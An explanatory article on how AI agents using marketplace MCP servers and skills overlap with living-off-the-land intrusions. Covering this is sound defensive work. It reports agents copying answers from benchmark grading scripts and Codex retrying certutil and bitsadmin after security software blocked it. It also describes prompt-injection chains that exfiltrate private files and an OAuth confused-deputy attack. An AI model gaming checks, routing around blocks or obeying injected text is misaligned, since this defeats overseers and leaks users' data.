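# Living-off-the-land techniques and AI agents that use tools from public marketplaces

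## What are living-off-the-land techniques, AI agents and tool marketplaces?

Living off the land means carrying out a computer intrusion with legitimate tools already on the victim's system instead of custom malware. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Many agents get their tools from public marketplaces, where almost anyone can publish a program or a set of written instructions. These agents do much of their work through the same shells and download programs that intruders have abused for years. Someone who gets a hostile tool into a marketplace may therefore not need malware, because the victim's machine already has both the utilities and an agent with permission to run them.

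### Living off the land

Living off the land means abusing a system's native tools and processes to blend in with normal activity. This definition comes from the usual reference on the practice, a guide for network defenders that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) issued in February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies had seen intruders, some of them working for the Chinese and Russian states, use the practice to get into critical infrastructure and stay there.

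Living-off-the-land techniques use system utilities, which are programs that ship with the operating system or that people commonly install on it. PowerShell is a Windows shell and scripting language that administrators use to automate routine jobs. Curl transfers data over a network, and developers use it to download installers and test web services. PsExec starts programs on another Windows machine, so support staff can work on it remotely. Ntdsutil maintains the database that stores a Windows network's accounts. A utility that intruders abuse is called a LOLBin, short for "living off the land binary", and CISA points defenders to public catalogues of LOLBins for Windows, Unix and macOS.

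The practice works partly because the utilities are already installed and trusted. They carry valid digital signatures, and administrators need them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches processes on a machine and blocks or reports suspicious behaviour, may therefore raise no alert when attackers use them. Vendors sometimes assume the utilities are safe, and administrators worried about disruption to their own work ask for exceptions. CISA's red teams, who break into networks with the owner's consent to test them, often found that every user could run LOLBins. Such blanket permissions widen the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out.

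Living-off-the-land intrusions also leave few conventional indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders collect from past intrusions and search for elsewhere, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or a suspicious network address. An intruder who brings no malicious file leaves no such fingerprint, and can easily vary many of the remaining traces.

Many organisations also lack a baseline, a record of what users, administrators and programs normally do on a network. Without one, an analyst who sees PowerShell start at three in the morning has no good way of telling a backup job from a break-in. Vulnerability scanners and automated management jobs make this harder because they perform so many privileged, odd-looking actions that, according to CISA, they can overwhelm analysts with log entries.

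Much of CISA's advice is about how an organisation can build a baseline. But an organisation can't stop trusting PowerShell while its administrators need it every day, and CISA concedes that even organisations that follow best practice find it hard to tell malicious use from legitimate use.

The guide draws on investigations of real intrusions and on red-team exercises, so it is good evidence that the practice works, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, cite a rough figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which found as of 2023 that six in ten detections pointed to living off the land instead of traditional malware. That figure covers only one vendor's own detections. The paper's title refers to an intruder using a language model the victim already has, which is a different problem from a marketplace tool that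 misleads the victim's own agent.

### How an agent works

An AI agent can take actions, while a chatbot only answers questions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as a program that reaches a language model (over the network or on the same machine), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, the file system or a browser. The definition is deliberately broad, covering commercial programming products such as Claude Code and Cursor as well as a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

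Suppose someone asks an agent to find last month's electricity bill in the downloads folder and email it to the landlord. The agent application, the program that runs the agent and connects it to tools, sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to list the files in the folder, and the application runs that step and returns the file names. Two look like electricity bills, so the model requests the text of both and identifies the one that covers last month. It then requests the email tool and fills in the address, subject line and attachment. Depending on its settings, the application sends the email immediately or requires the user's approval first. The tool returns a confirmation, the model writes a short closing message, and the loop ends.

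The model only produces text. The application and the tools carry out the actions, and the model learns about the folder only through the text they return. The tools also limit what the agent can do. Without an email tool, or a more general tool that can do the same job, such as a browser or a shell, the agent can't email the bill. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls this set of possible actions the agent's action space. He distinguishes it from autonomy, which depends on how the user has configured the application, not on which tools it has.

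### The Model Context Protocol

Few applications come with every tool their users want. Before late 2024, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service, so 10 applications and 50 services could need 500 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each service implements the standard once, for a total of 60 implementations. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in 2025, and Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that December.

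An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Despite the name, many of these servers run on the user's own laptop. The agent application (the "host" in the MCP documentation) creates a client for each server it connects to, and that client handles the messages.

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The application requests the available tools with a tools/list message. The server replies with a specification of each tool, which gives its name, its inputs and usually a plain-language description. The application passes these specifications to the model. Once the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, the client sends the server a tools/call message containing the tool's name and inputs. The server runs its code and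 returns a result, which goes back to the model for the next turn of the loop.

For the electricity bill, the tool might send a message through Gmail. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that do this. Some of their code repositories have no stars (marks of approval from users on GitHub, where developers host code), and one has 1,015. The most recent update was 15 days old in one case and 480 days old in another. The model chooses from the tools the application has given it, based on names and descriptions written by the tools' publishers.

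The protocol is still changing. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a client states with every request which features it supports. It may also ask up front which features the server supports, but does not have to.

A server can be local or remote. The application starts a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output streams (called stdio in the documentation). Canale and Soulis list npx and uvx among the usual ways to start one; both can fetch a package and run it in a single step. The server that gives Claude Desktop access to the user's files is local. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the application reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of Sentry, a software error-tracking service, which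 runs its server on its own platform.

A local server runs a stranger's code on the user's machine with the permissions of the user's account. A remote server runs its code elsewhere, but any data the agent sends to it leaves the user's machine, and the operator can change the code without the user installing an update.

### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A skill for the landlord's bill might explain how to recognise an electricity bill and which address to use. A server runs code, whereas the text of a skill has no effect until the application gives it to the model. The agent then follows the instructions using whatever tools it already has.

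*What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), a report by the security company Snyk, describes skills as instruction files that shape an agent's behaviour, and warns that people may share and modify them outside normal code review. That seems right, since a page of prose does not look like software. Still, skills and servers differ only in degree, because the model also reads the text descriptions of a server's tools, and a skill can include scripts or tell the agent to run a command.

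### Marketplaces

A marketplace is a public registry or catalogue from which users or agents install MCP servers, skills or extensions. Many of these sites are closer to notice boards than shops. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), anyone can register and publish an MCP server that follows the specification, and catalogues such as mcp.so and PulseMCP send visitors to the server's GitHub repository.

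The official MCP registry is also open to anyone. A publisher registers a server under a name, and agent applications look up that name when they install the server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. Of these records, 73.1% point to a package to install and 35.9% to a remote address, so at least 9% offer both. None of them lists the server's tools, because the registry's format has no field for tool definitions. Each record describes the server and gives its location, but seeing the tools requires reading the source code or connecting to the server.

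In February 2026, Stein put the registry at roughly a tenth the size of the Smithery marketplace. Kraishan's August count of the registry is about twice the number of listings that Tang and colleagues collected from Smithery. Either the registry has grown very quickly or people count it differently.

Tang and colleagues gathered listings from 17 other marketplaces and checked which listings led to a repository with usable code. Developers can submit servers to these marketplaces, and the operators index each server with a description, a link and a category. Some operators are companies, such as Baidu, and others are individuals, such as the developer idoubi, who runs mcp.so.

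| Marketplace | Operator | Listings | Listings with usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcpmarket.cn | Lingxi Yidong | 137,327 | 134,905 |
| Glama | Glama LLC | 61,213 | 57,696 |
| MCP World | Baidu | 45,340 | 44,611 |
| PulseMCP | Antanavicius and others | 22,021 | 21,355 |
| mcp.so | idoubi | 17,858 | 15,922 |
| Smithery | Clavia, Inc. | 10,338 | 2,906 |
| Cline's MCP Marketplace | Cline Bot Inc. | 199 | 194 |
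| All 17 | | 414,733 | 368,754 |

The bottom row counts many servers more than once. After Tang and colleagues merged listings that share a repository, 124,267 projects remained, about a third of the usable listings. Mcpmarket.cn alone has more usable listings than that, so it must list some repositories repeatedly, perhaps because one repository can hold several servers. A defensible count of MCP servers could be anywhere from about 20,000 to several hundred thousand, depending on the catalogue and on what counts as one server.

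Much less data is available on the number of skills. ClawHub, which developed around the personal agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh are public catalogues of skills. Snyk analysed 3,984 skills from the two catalogues in an earlier study, so together they held at least that many at the time, but the figure is a poor guide to their size today. The Cursor marketplace serves only users of the Cursor code editor, and neither Kraishan nor Tang and colleagues cover it.

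### How widely people use them

Canale and Soulis cite two figures on adoption, and both look different in their original sources. One, that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, comes from Snyk's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, published in June 2026. Snyk sells software for governing such tools, and its sample includes early adopters of that software, so these developers may well use agents more than most. An installed server may also go unused. In the same scan, 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments, and among those with MCP servers, the top 1% ran 13 or more at once. Skills were less common. In a separate analysis of business customers, 22.8% of developers had at least one.

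Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. In the landlord example, the agent uses perception tools to list and read the files and an action tool to send the email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

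"Usage" here means downloads from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts. A download records an installation, which is weak evidence of how often an agent later calls the tool. A developer who installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine every morning may add to the count each time, while use of a remote server isn't counted at all. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

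The 65% is weighted by downloads. Only 36% of the tools that Stein collected are action tools, but they account for most of the downloads. He attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with it on the type of tool 81% of the time. Errors at that rate could substantially change the estimated share, but they would have to change over time to produce a 38-point rise, so the upward trend is probably real.

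It is less clear who is installing these tools. Stein classes 67% of the tools as software development and related IT work, whereas Tang and colleagues find that 85% serve other domains. They studied different collections and used different categories. Stein matched tools to tasks in a US database of occupations, while Tang and colleagues built their own scheme from the tools' functions. Downloads are a better guide to whose machines are exposed, and software tools account for 90% of downloads in Stein's data. For now, the exposed machines mostly belong to programmers, who use shells and download programs all day.

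## What can a marketplace tool reach once an agent is connected to it?

A local server can reach almost everything the user's account can, including files, stored keys and the network. A server whose only tool tells the time starts with the same rights as one that manages files. A remote server can't read the user's disk, but it can use any access the user has granted it to services such as Gmail or GitHub.

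### One installation, step by step

The Model Context Protocol documentation uses an official server called Filesystem as its installation example. The server lets Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Windows and macOS, read, create, move and search for files. An ordinary installation grants this access, without any attacker involved.

The user first adds an entry to a configuration file, with a name for the server, the program that will start it (npx), the package to fetch and a list of folders, such as Desktop and Downloads. Nothing runs yet, but the entry determines which program Claude Desktop will start, so anyone who can write to this file can choose what runs on the machine. The file may also hold secrets. The documentation's example entry for a web-search server includes an API key, a password that a program uses to identify itself to a service.

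The user then restarts Claude Desktop, which runs the program in the entry. Npx downloads the package from npm. The example includes an option that confirms the installation automatically, without prompting the user. This puts the publisher's code on the machine, along with any other packages it depends on. The user has seen the package's name but probably not its code. If the entry specifies the latest version instead of a fixed one, each later start can fetch new code, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), an article on a whitepaper by the security vendor Noma Security.

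Once npx has the package, the server starts as a child process, meaning a program launched by another program. Its code can then read and change files, open network connections and start other programs, all before the model has received any information about its tools. The user's only consent so far is the edit to the configuration file.

Claude Desktop passes the list of allowed folders to the server and relies on the server's code to enforce it. A hostile server could therefore read the rest of the user's files.

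Next, Claude Desktop requests the list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the model. The user can click an indicator in the window to see the same list. From then on, the publisher's text can influence what the agent does, even if the agent never calls the tools.

The first tool call comes when the user asks, for example, which work documents are in the Downloads folder. Claude Desktop shows the model's request to use a tool, and the user approves it. A different tool might create or move a file. The inputs sent to a server can contain anything from the conversation, including text that another server returned earlier, so a server may receive data it couldn't have fetched itself.

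Each of these approvals covers only the request on the screen. A hostile server's code may do something else while it handles that request, and it has been running since the application started. The documentation's claim that the approvals give the user "full control over what Claude can access and modify" is therefore fair only for Claude's own requests to an honest server.

A skill can act only through the tools the agent already has. It can do little in an agent without a shell or network access, but in a programming agent it can run commands through the shell.

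### Why a local server has the user's own rights

Operating systems mostly assign rights to accounts, not to individual programs. Claude Desktop and any program it launches run under the account of the person who opened it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server launched this way "runs with your user account permissions", so it can do anything to a file that the user could do by hand.

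On a programmer's laptop, a local server can reach much more than documents. According to PolicyLayer's *What is a Local MCP Server?*, a vendor's glossary entry, it can use the same SSH keys and cloud credentials as its user. SSH keys let a developer log in to other machines, often without a password, so a hostile MCP server on one laptop could use them to get into a company's servers. It would not normally have administrator rights on the laptop, but it may not need them if the valuable data is in the user's folders or on a machine the user can log in to.

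Local servers can also use services the user is already logged in to. Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* recommends desktop extensions, which are installable packages that run local servers, partly because they work with the user's existing browser sessions and single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once for many services. The employee doesn't have to log in again, and the company doesn't have to open its firewall. A hostile extension would also be able to use those logins without a firewall change.

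A server that isn't malicious can also expose the machine. Some local servers listen on a network port instead of using stdio, and a malicious web page in the user's browser may be able to reach that port if the server doesn't check where requests come from. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that local servers use stdio, or require an access token if they use HTTP.

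The maintainers don't regard the inherited rights as a vulnerability. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that stdio "is not a sandbox". A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. Anyone who wants to run a local server in one has to set it up separately.

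### Remote servers and access tokens

A remote server that sends the landlord's electricity bill needs access to the user's mail account. Usually it gets an access token, a string that a service issues so that a program can act for a user without knowing the password. Services issue most of these tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an application access their mail. Each token has scopes, which specify what its holder may do.

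Emailing a bill requires only permission to send mail. If the server asks for full access to the mailbox and the user agrees, the token used to send the bill can also be used to read years of correspondence. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, this tends to happen when a server publishes every scope it supports and the application requests them all at the start. Anyone who then finds the token in a log file gets all the access it grants. People also have a reason to put off revoking the token, because that stops every task that depends on it. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when a task needs them.

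API keys can be worse, because many of them, such as the web-search key in the configuration file, remain valid until someone revokes them. Any program running under the user's account can normally read that file, so one hostile local server could collect every other server's keys. Deleting the hostile server afterwards would not revoke the stolen keys.

Tokens can also end up with the wrong program. A token normally has an audience, the service it is meant for. In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it unchanged to another service, such as a code-hosting site. The site's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes incidents harder to investigate. The server also can't reliably tell its own clients apart, and a thief with a stolen token can use the server to reach the site. The protocol's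 authorization specification forbids token passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token and requires servers to check that the token is for them.

Poor token handling can create a confused deputy, a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The guidance describes one such case, illustrated here with a code-hosting site. A company runs an MCP server that connects many agent applications to the site. The server identifies itself to the site with the same client ID for every application.

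1. A developer connects her agent and approves access to her repositories. The site stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved this client ID.
2. An attacker registers his own application with the MCP server and sends her a link that starts a new request for access.
3. She clicks it. The site finds the cookie and the familiar ID, and skips the approval screen.
4. The MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now use the server to act in her account.

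She approved access once, for her own agent, and the attacker benefited from that approval. The attack depends on four conditions: a fixed client ID, open registration of applications, remembered consent at the site, and no consent screen on the MCP server itself. The guidance requires the server to get the user's approval for each application before contacting the site, which removes the last condition.

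A remote server can sometimes reach systems on the user's side as well. During login, the server supplies web addresses that the application visits. A malicious server could supply addresses inside a company network, or the address of a cloud service that gives credentials to machines on that network, and the application's error messages might send the responses back to the server. If the application opens a login address through a shell, part of the address could run as a command. The exposure depends on where the application runs. According to Anthropic's *Desktop extensions*, Claude connects to remote servers from Anthropic's infrastructure, so a request made this way should not start inside the user's network.

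### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is a systemic flaw. Anthropic replied that this behaviour is expected.

OX and Anthropic agree on how this works. An application that uses stdio takes a command from its configuration and runs it with the rights of its own account. Developers usually get this function from an official software development kit (SDK), a library they build into their products. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (RCE stands for remote code execution) reports OX's finding that the SDK doesn't check whether the command is meant to start an MCP server. If the command does something else, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run. Anthropic replied that this behavior is expected.

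OX's argument is strongest for products in which someone other than the user can influence the launch command. On a laptop, the user normally writes the configuration, but developers also build the SDKs into web services and programming tools. *MCP stdio code execution risk*, a post by the security firm Cantina, explains that if a stranger's input, a model's output or a writable file can change the launch command, untrusted text can directly cause programs to run. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, which is openly critical of Anthropic, reports that OX found the same kind of vulnerability in LangFlow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Cursor, Windsurf and other products. It counts at least 14 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Since so many separate teams made the same mistake with the same library, it makes sense to prevent it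 in the library.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed. Applications would start servers from a fixed manifest instead of a free-form command. The SDK would block high-risk programs by default, including PowerShell, curl and the Unix shells, which living-off-the-land intruders also use. Developers who build launch commands from changing inputs would have to switch on an option marked as dangerous. Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

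The best case for Anthropic is that the function is meant to launch a program the user has chosen. Another security company, ARMO, argued that this is no more dangerous than npm install, the usual command for installing JavaScript packages. By this reasoning, people should check an MCP server as carefully as they check any other package. The validation OX wants is also difficult in practice, because the application can't learn whether a program answers MCP messages until the program is running. A hostile server would pass that test anyway, since it can answer the messages correctly while stealing files. Blocking shells wouldn't stop it either if npx remained available, because npx can fetch and run a hostile package.

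Anthropic's case also rests on permission. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires any application with one-click installation to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The user at least knows whether they meant to install something. But their approval is a weak check on the package itself, because they can learn almost nothing about its code from a command that names it.

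Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different victims in mind. A check on the launch command does little to protect someone who chooses to install a server that turns out to be hostile. If an outsider can change the command on a web service, a permission prompt is little help to the operator because the outsider can run the command without anyone seeing a prompt. OX has the better argument for web services, since an explicit option for commands built from changing inputs would add little work for honest developers and make it harder to create a careless design by accident. On a personal machine, Anthropic is right that running the server means trusting its code, although that doesn't help someone who has misjudged the publisher.

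The problem was known before April. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), published in March, noted several critical CVEs and cases of leaked data in MCP deployments. The scope of MCP's own Security Interest Group includes process isolation and the handling of secrets for stdio servers.

### How harmless tools combine

Even without a hostile server or a badly handled token, an agent can leak data through tools that all work as intended. This takes one tool that reads untrusted content, another that reads private data and a third that sends data out. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and if the agent follows them, it fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker.

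Suppose an agent can read web pages and incoming email, both of which may contain text from strangers. It can also read the user's files, chat history and customer database, and it can send data out only through an email tool. That gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 possible leak paths. Adding a tool that posts to a public forum doubles the number to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, even though that tool can't read anything private. Removing both sending tools would reduce the number to zero if no other tool can send data.

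The product counts possible paths, and some are much easier to exploit than others. It also assumes that each tool has one role, but mail tools often have more than one, since an inbox contains both private mail and messages from strangers. Reviewing tools one at a time misses this problem. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a real case in which an attacker got an agent to combine a file reader with a network tool and so took data from private GitHub repositories.

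Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied such combinations at scale and called them parasitic toolchain attacks. They assume an attacker who can't break into the agent application, the model or any server, and who doesn't need to know which tools or files the victim has. The attacker can only publish text where the agent will read it and operate an address that receives the stolen data. In their opening example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one post contains hidden instructions. The model becomes a confused deputy, using the user's rights for the attacker, when the agent reads a configuration file containing API keys and emails the contents to the attacker. The agent then shows the user an ordinary list of posts.

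The researchers blame two features of MCP. Text that a tool retrieves enters the same context the model uses to choose its next action, and nothing there separates data from instructions. The protocol also has no fine-grained way to enforce least privilege, which means giving each component only the rights its task needs. An agent asked to summarise a web page can therefore also call the mail tool, if the user has connected one.

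To test the attack, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, preferring popular tools. They ran each chain ten times in the Cursor code editor, which they set to run tools without approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, which was enough for them to count a chain as working. Their results add up to 36 leaks in 100 runs. The most reliable chain read a web page, opened a local file and sent it through Gmail, and it worked in eight of its ten runs. Another used a single Microsoft 365 mail server for all three steps and worked three times. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to follow such a path because the tools are so unrelated.

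They then tried the web, file and Gmail chain with different models in five agent applications, using three versions of the malicious text. These are the totals across all the applications and versions:

| Model | Runs that leaked data | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
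| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

The model matters a great deal, but the application may matter more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They conclude that a given model behaves similarly in different applications, yet GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in only 3 of 60 runs elsewhere.

The two zero success rates are encouraging, but they came from three fixed texts. An attacker can keep rewriting the instructions until something works, and 75 failures don't rule out a success rate of a few per cent. All these models are also at least a year old. However, the experiment left out the approval prompts that some users keep on, so its success rates can't be applied directly to everyday use.

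The study also includes a census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from PulseMCP, MCP Market and a public list on GitHub. A language model read the tool descriptions and flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky. After running the flagged tools and having three people review the results, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all those in the census, could serve as at least one link in a chain. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with a small overlap. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of the servers in the census. The true share is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required credentials that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others wouldn't run reliably.

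Few of the servers offer all three capabilities, but people install several at once. On the study's figures, someone who picked five of the servers at random would have about a 5% chance of getting all three capabilities. With 13 servers, the number that Snyk's heaviest users reach, the chance would be about 34%. Real users don't choose at random, so these percentages only illustrate how quickly the risk grows as people add servers.

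Noma Security's 2026 figures are much higher. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) reports Noma's finding that 76% of the MCP servers in organisations have high-risk capabilities and that 62% of popular skills have at least one risky characteristic. The most common is the ability to change state or data, which Noma found in 60% of servers and 57% of skills. Noma also describes five "toxic" combinations of capabilities. In one, which is essentially the path that Zhao and colleagues tested, untrusted text enters through a document search and sensitive data leaves through an external connection.

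The 76% and 27.2% figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Noma looked at servers that organisations had deployed, while Zhao and colleagues looked at public listings and counted only three capabilities, which they confirmed by running the tools. Noma's category of changing data is also very broad. It could presumably include a tool that adds an appointment to a calendar, which is far less dangerous than one that deletes a database. As a vendor, Noma also has an interest in reporting a high number. Its figures are better evidence of how much power organisations give their agents than of how likely those agents are to cause harm.

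Noma's narrower finding that one in four popular servers allows arbitrary code execution is more worrying. Zhao and colleagues found only two tools in their census that could perform all three steps of a leak, and one of them simply runs commands. With a command runner, an agent can download a web page, read a private file and send its contents elsewhere, using utilities already on the machine. Many programming agents have a shell from the start, so they can perform all three steps before their users install anything from a marketplace.

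## Why do agents call system utilities, and how does that help attackers?

Agents call system utilities because a shell lets them do almost any job on a computer through one tool, and because developers train and configure them to use it. This makes attacks harder to notice, because ordinary agents now do many things that used to suggest an intruder. It also lets a hostile add-on (a server, skill or extension that works against its user) attack with programs already on the machine.

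### Why a shell suits an agent

A purpose-built tool does one job, such as sending an email, while a shell can start any program on the machine and pass one program's output to the next. An agent with a simple set of file tools might need dozens of calls to find the ten largest files in a folder, and the model would have to read every result. One line of shell code can list the files, sort them by size and return the top ten.

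Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured how much this matters in office work. They gave two models the same tasks with different sets of tools. Some runs had only purpose-built tools, some had only Bash (the usual shell on Linux), and some had both. The 174 tasks in the first benchmark take place in a simulated software company. The 480 tasks in the second come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. These are the average scores:

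| Tasks | Model | Purpose-built tools only | Shell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| Software company | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Banking, consulting and law | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| Banking, consulting and law | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Using only a shell was also cheaper. The models processed 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, and Opus's average cost on the software-company tasks fell from $1.20 to $0.37.

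The size of the gap depends partly on the quality of the purpose-built tools. The software-company benchmark came with none, so the researchers wrote 60, and a better set might have performed better. In corporate law, the choice of tools made little difference. But adding purpose-built tools to a shell brought no detectable improvement, and agents that had both kept using the shell. In the software-company tasks where they used it, they made a median of six shell calls per task. Agents would therefore probably keep using the shell even if a marketplace offered many good tools.

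A shell also lets agents take shortcuts that nobody planned. During development of Mak and colleagues' experiment, some agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts instead of doing the work. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. The researchers had to block one shortcut and use encryption to prevent the other. An earlier benchmark, *MCPWorld* (2025), deliberately allowed such shortcuts. Adding Bash to an agent that had only MCP tools raised its success rate, although some of the agent's shortcuts skipped steps where the benchmark checked progress.

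### Training, product design and persistence

Developers train models to use shells. Anthropic describes the format of its shell tool as "trained-in" and reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used that format and a few others. Mak and colleagues claim more broadly that leading models learn Bash as a native way of acting. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), every leading model can already use GitHub's command-line program, so describing it to an agent takes close to zero tokens.

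Models very likely learned about particular utilities from the manuals, forum answers and scripts in their training text. This is an inference, based on how many command-line solutions to everyday problems are on the web. Training a model to use a shell tool explains why an agent uses a shell, but not how it knows that an obscure Windows program can download files.

Sometimes an agent calls a utility because its application offers no other tool for the job. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives several examples. On macOS and Linux, the application leaves out its own search tools by default, so Claude searches with the shell commands find and grep. The file-reading tool can't list a directory, so Claude uses a shell command to do it. The web tool rejects addresses on the user's own machine and returns an error that directs Claude to curl.

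On Windows, Claude treats PowerShell as its main shell when the PowerShell tool is on, as it is by default for many users. To make scripts work on ordinary machines, the application starts PowerShell with a setting that overrides the machine's default policy against running them, but not company-wide policies. Intruders often use the same setting.

Anthropic also encourages Claude Code users to choose command-line programs, which it calls the "most context-efficient way to interact with external services". Efficiency matters because a model's context can hold only a limited amount of text, and the model performs worse as it fills up. Anthropic adds that Claude can learn an unfamiliar program from its help text. So when Claude Code runs curl or PowerShell, it is often working as Anthropic intended.

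Another reason is that agents usually try again when a command fails, since the model receives the failure as more text to respond to. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a test that it can run repeatedly until its work passes. Users can also set a goal, and Claude then keeps working until a separate evaluator judges the goal met or the application stops the run.

This repetition is well documented, but switching from one utility to another is harder to measure. In the shell-only runs on the software-company tasks, 7.9% of shell calls failed. After 76.3% of those failures, the next call started with the same command, so the agents usually adjusted a command before trying something else. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, 4.4% of calls failed, and the next call started with the same command after 55.8% of those failures. The remaining cases aren't all switches to an alternative. In one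 example from Mak and colleagues, an agent ran Python, checked which folder it was in and then ran Python again.

### What Sophos recorded in June 2026

The best-known evidence from real machines is *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis by X-Ops, the threat research unit of the security company Sophos. It covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines that run Sophos's endpoint software, and examines which detection rules fired on agents and the programs they started. Blocking rules stop an action, while silent rules only record it. Sophos grouped the hits mainly by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, and counted them by unique machine.

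| Tactic | What the rules look for | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Attempts to get stored passwords, keys or login data | 56.2% | Below 10% |
| Execution | Suspicious ways of running code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Attempts to avoid detection | Below 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Traffic like that between an intruder and a victim's machine | Below 4.1% | 34.0% |

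Counting machines rather than rule hits stops one busy agent from dominating the results, but it also hides how often each agent triggered a rule. Sophos attributes the spread of silent hits to agents that make network calls, start other programs and write commands in patterns that intruders also use.

Another 4.1% of the blocking hits fell into Sophos's own "Disrupt" category. In these cases, a protection that switches on during a suspected attack stopped an agent from running a program with a low reputation score. None of the programs the researchers examined appeared malicious.

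One rule accounts for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It fires when a program decrypts a browser's stored credentials through the Data Protection API, a Windows service that encrypts secrets for each user account. Sophos traced this behaviour to GStack, a popular pack of skills for programming agents. Its browse skill lets an agent operate a web browser.

In the case Sophos shows, Claude Code used this skill through Bash. The skill's program started Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and Node.js started PowerShell, which decrypted the browser data. Windows allowed this because PowerShell was running under the user's account. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign, since the agent was automating a browser session. But a thief's program would decrypt the data in the same way, and Sophos thinks the rule was right to fire.

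The Codex case involves no add-on. Codex tried to download a Python installer with certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also fetch files, and Sophos blocked the attempt. One second later, Codex tried again with a different save location, and Sophos blocked that too. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations, which all failed. Three seconds after those, it switched to bitsadmin, a Windows program for managing file transfers, and a different rule blocked it.

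The installer was genuine and came from python.org. But intruders have used both utilities to download malware for years, and Sophos reports that nobody had prompted Codex to use them. Sophos thinks such switching distinguishes a live intruder from a simple script. If the error text didn't mention security software, the model had no evidence that someone had forbidden the download, and trying another utility was sensible.

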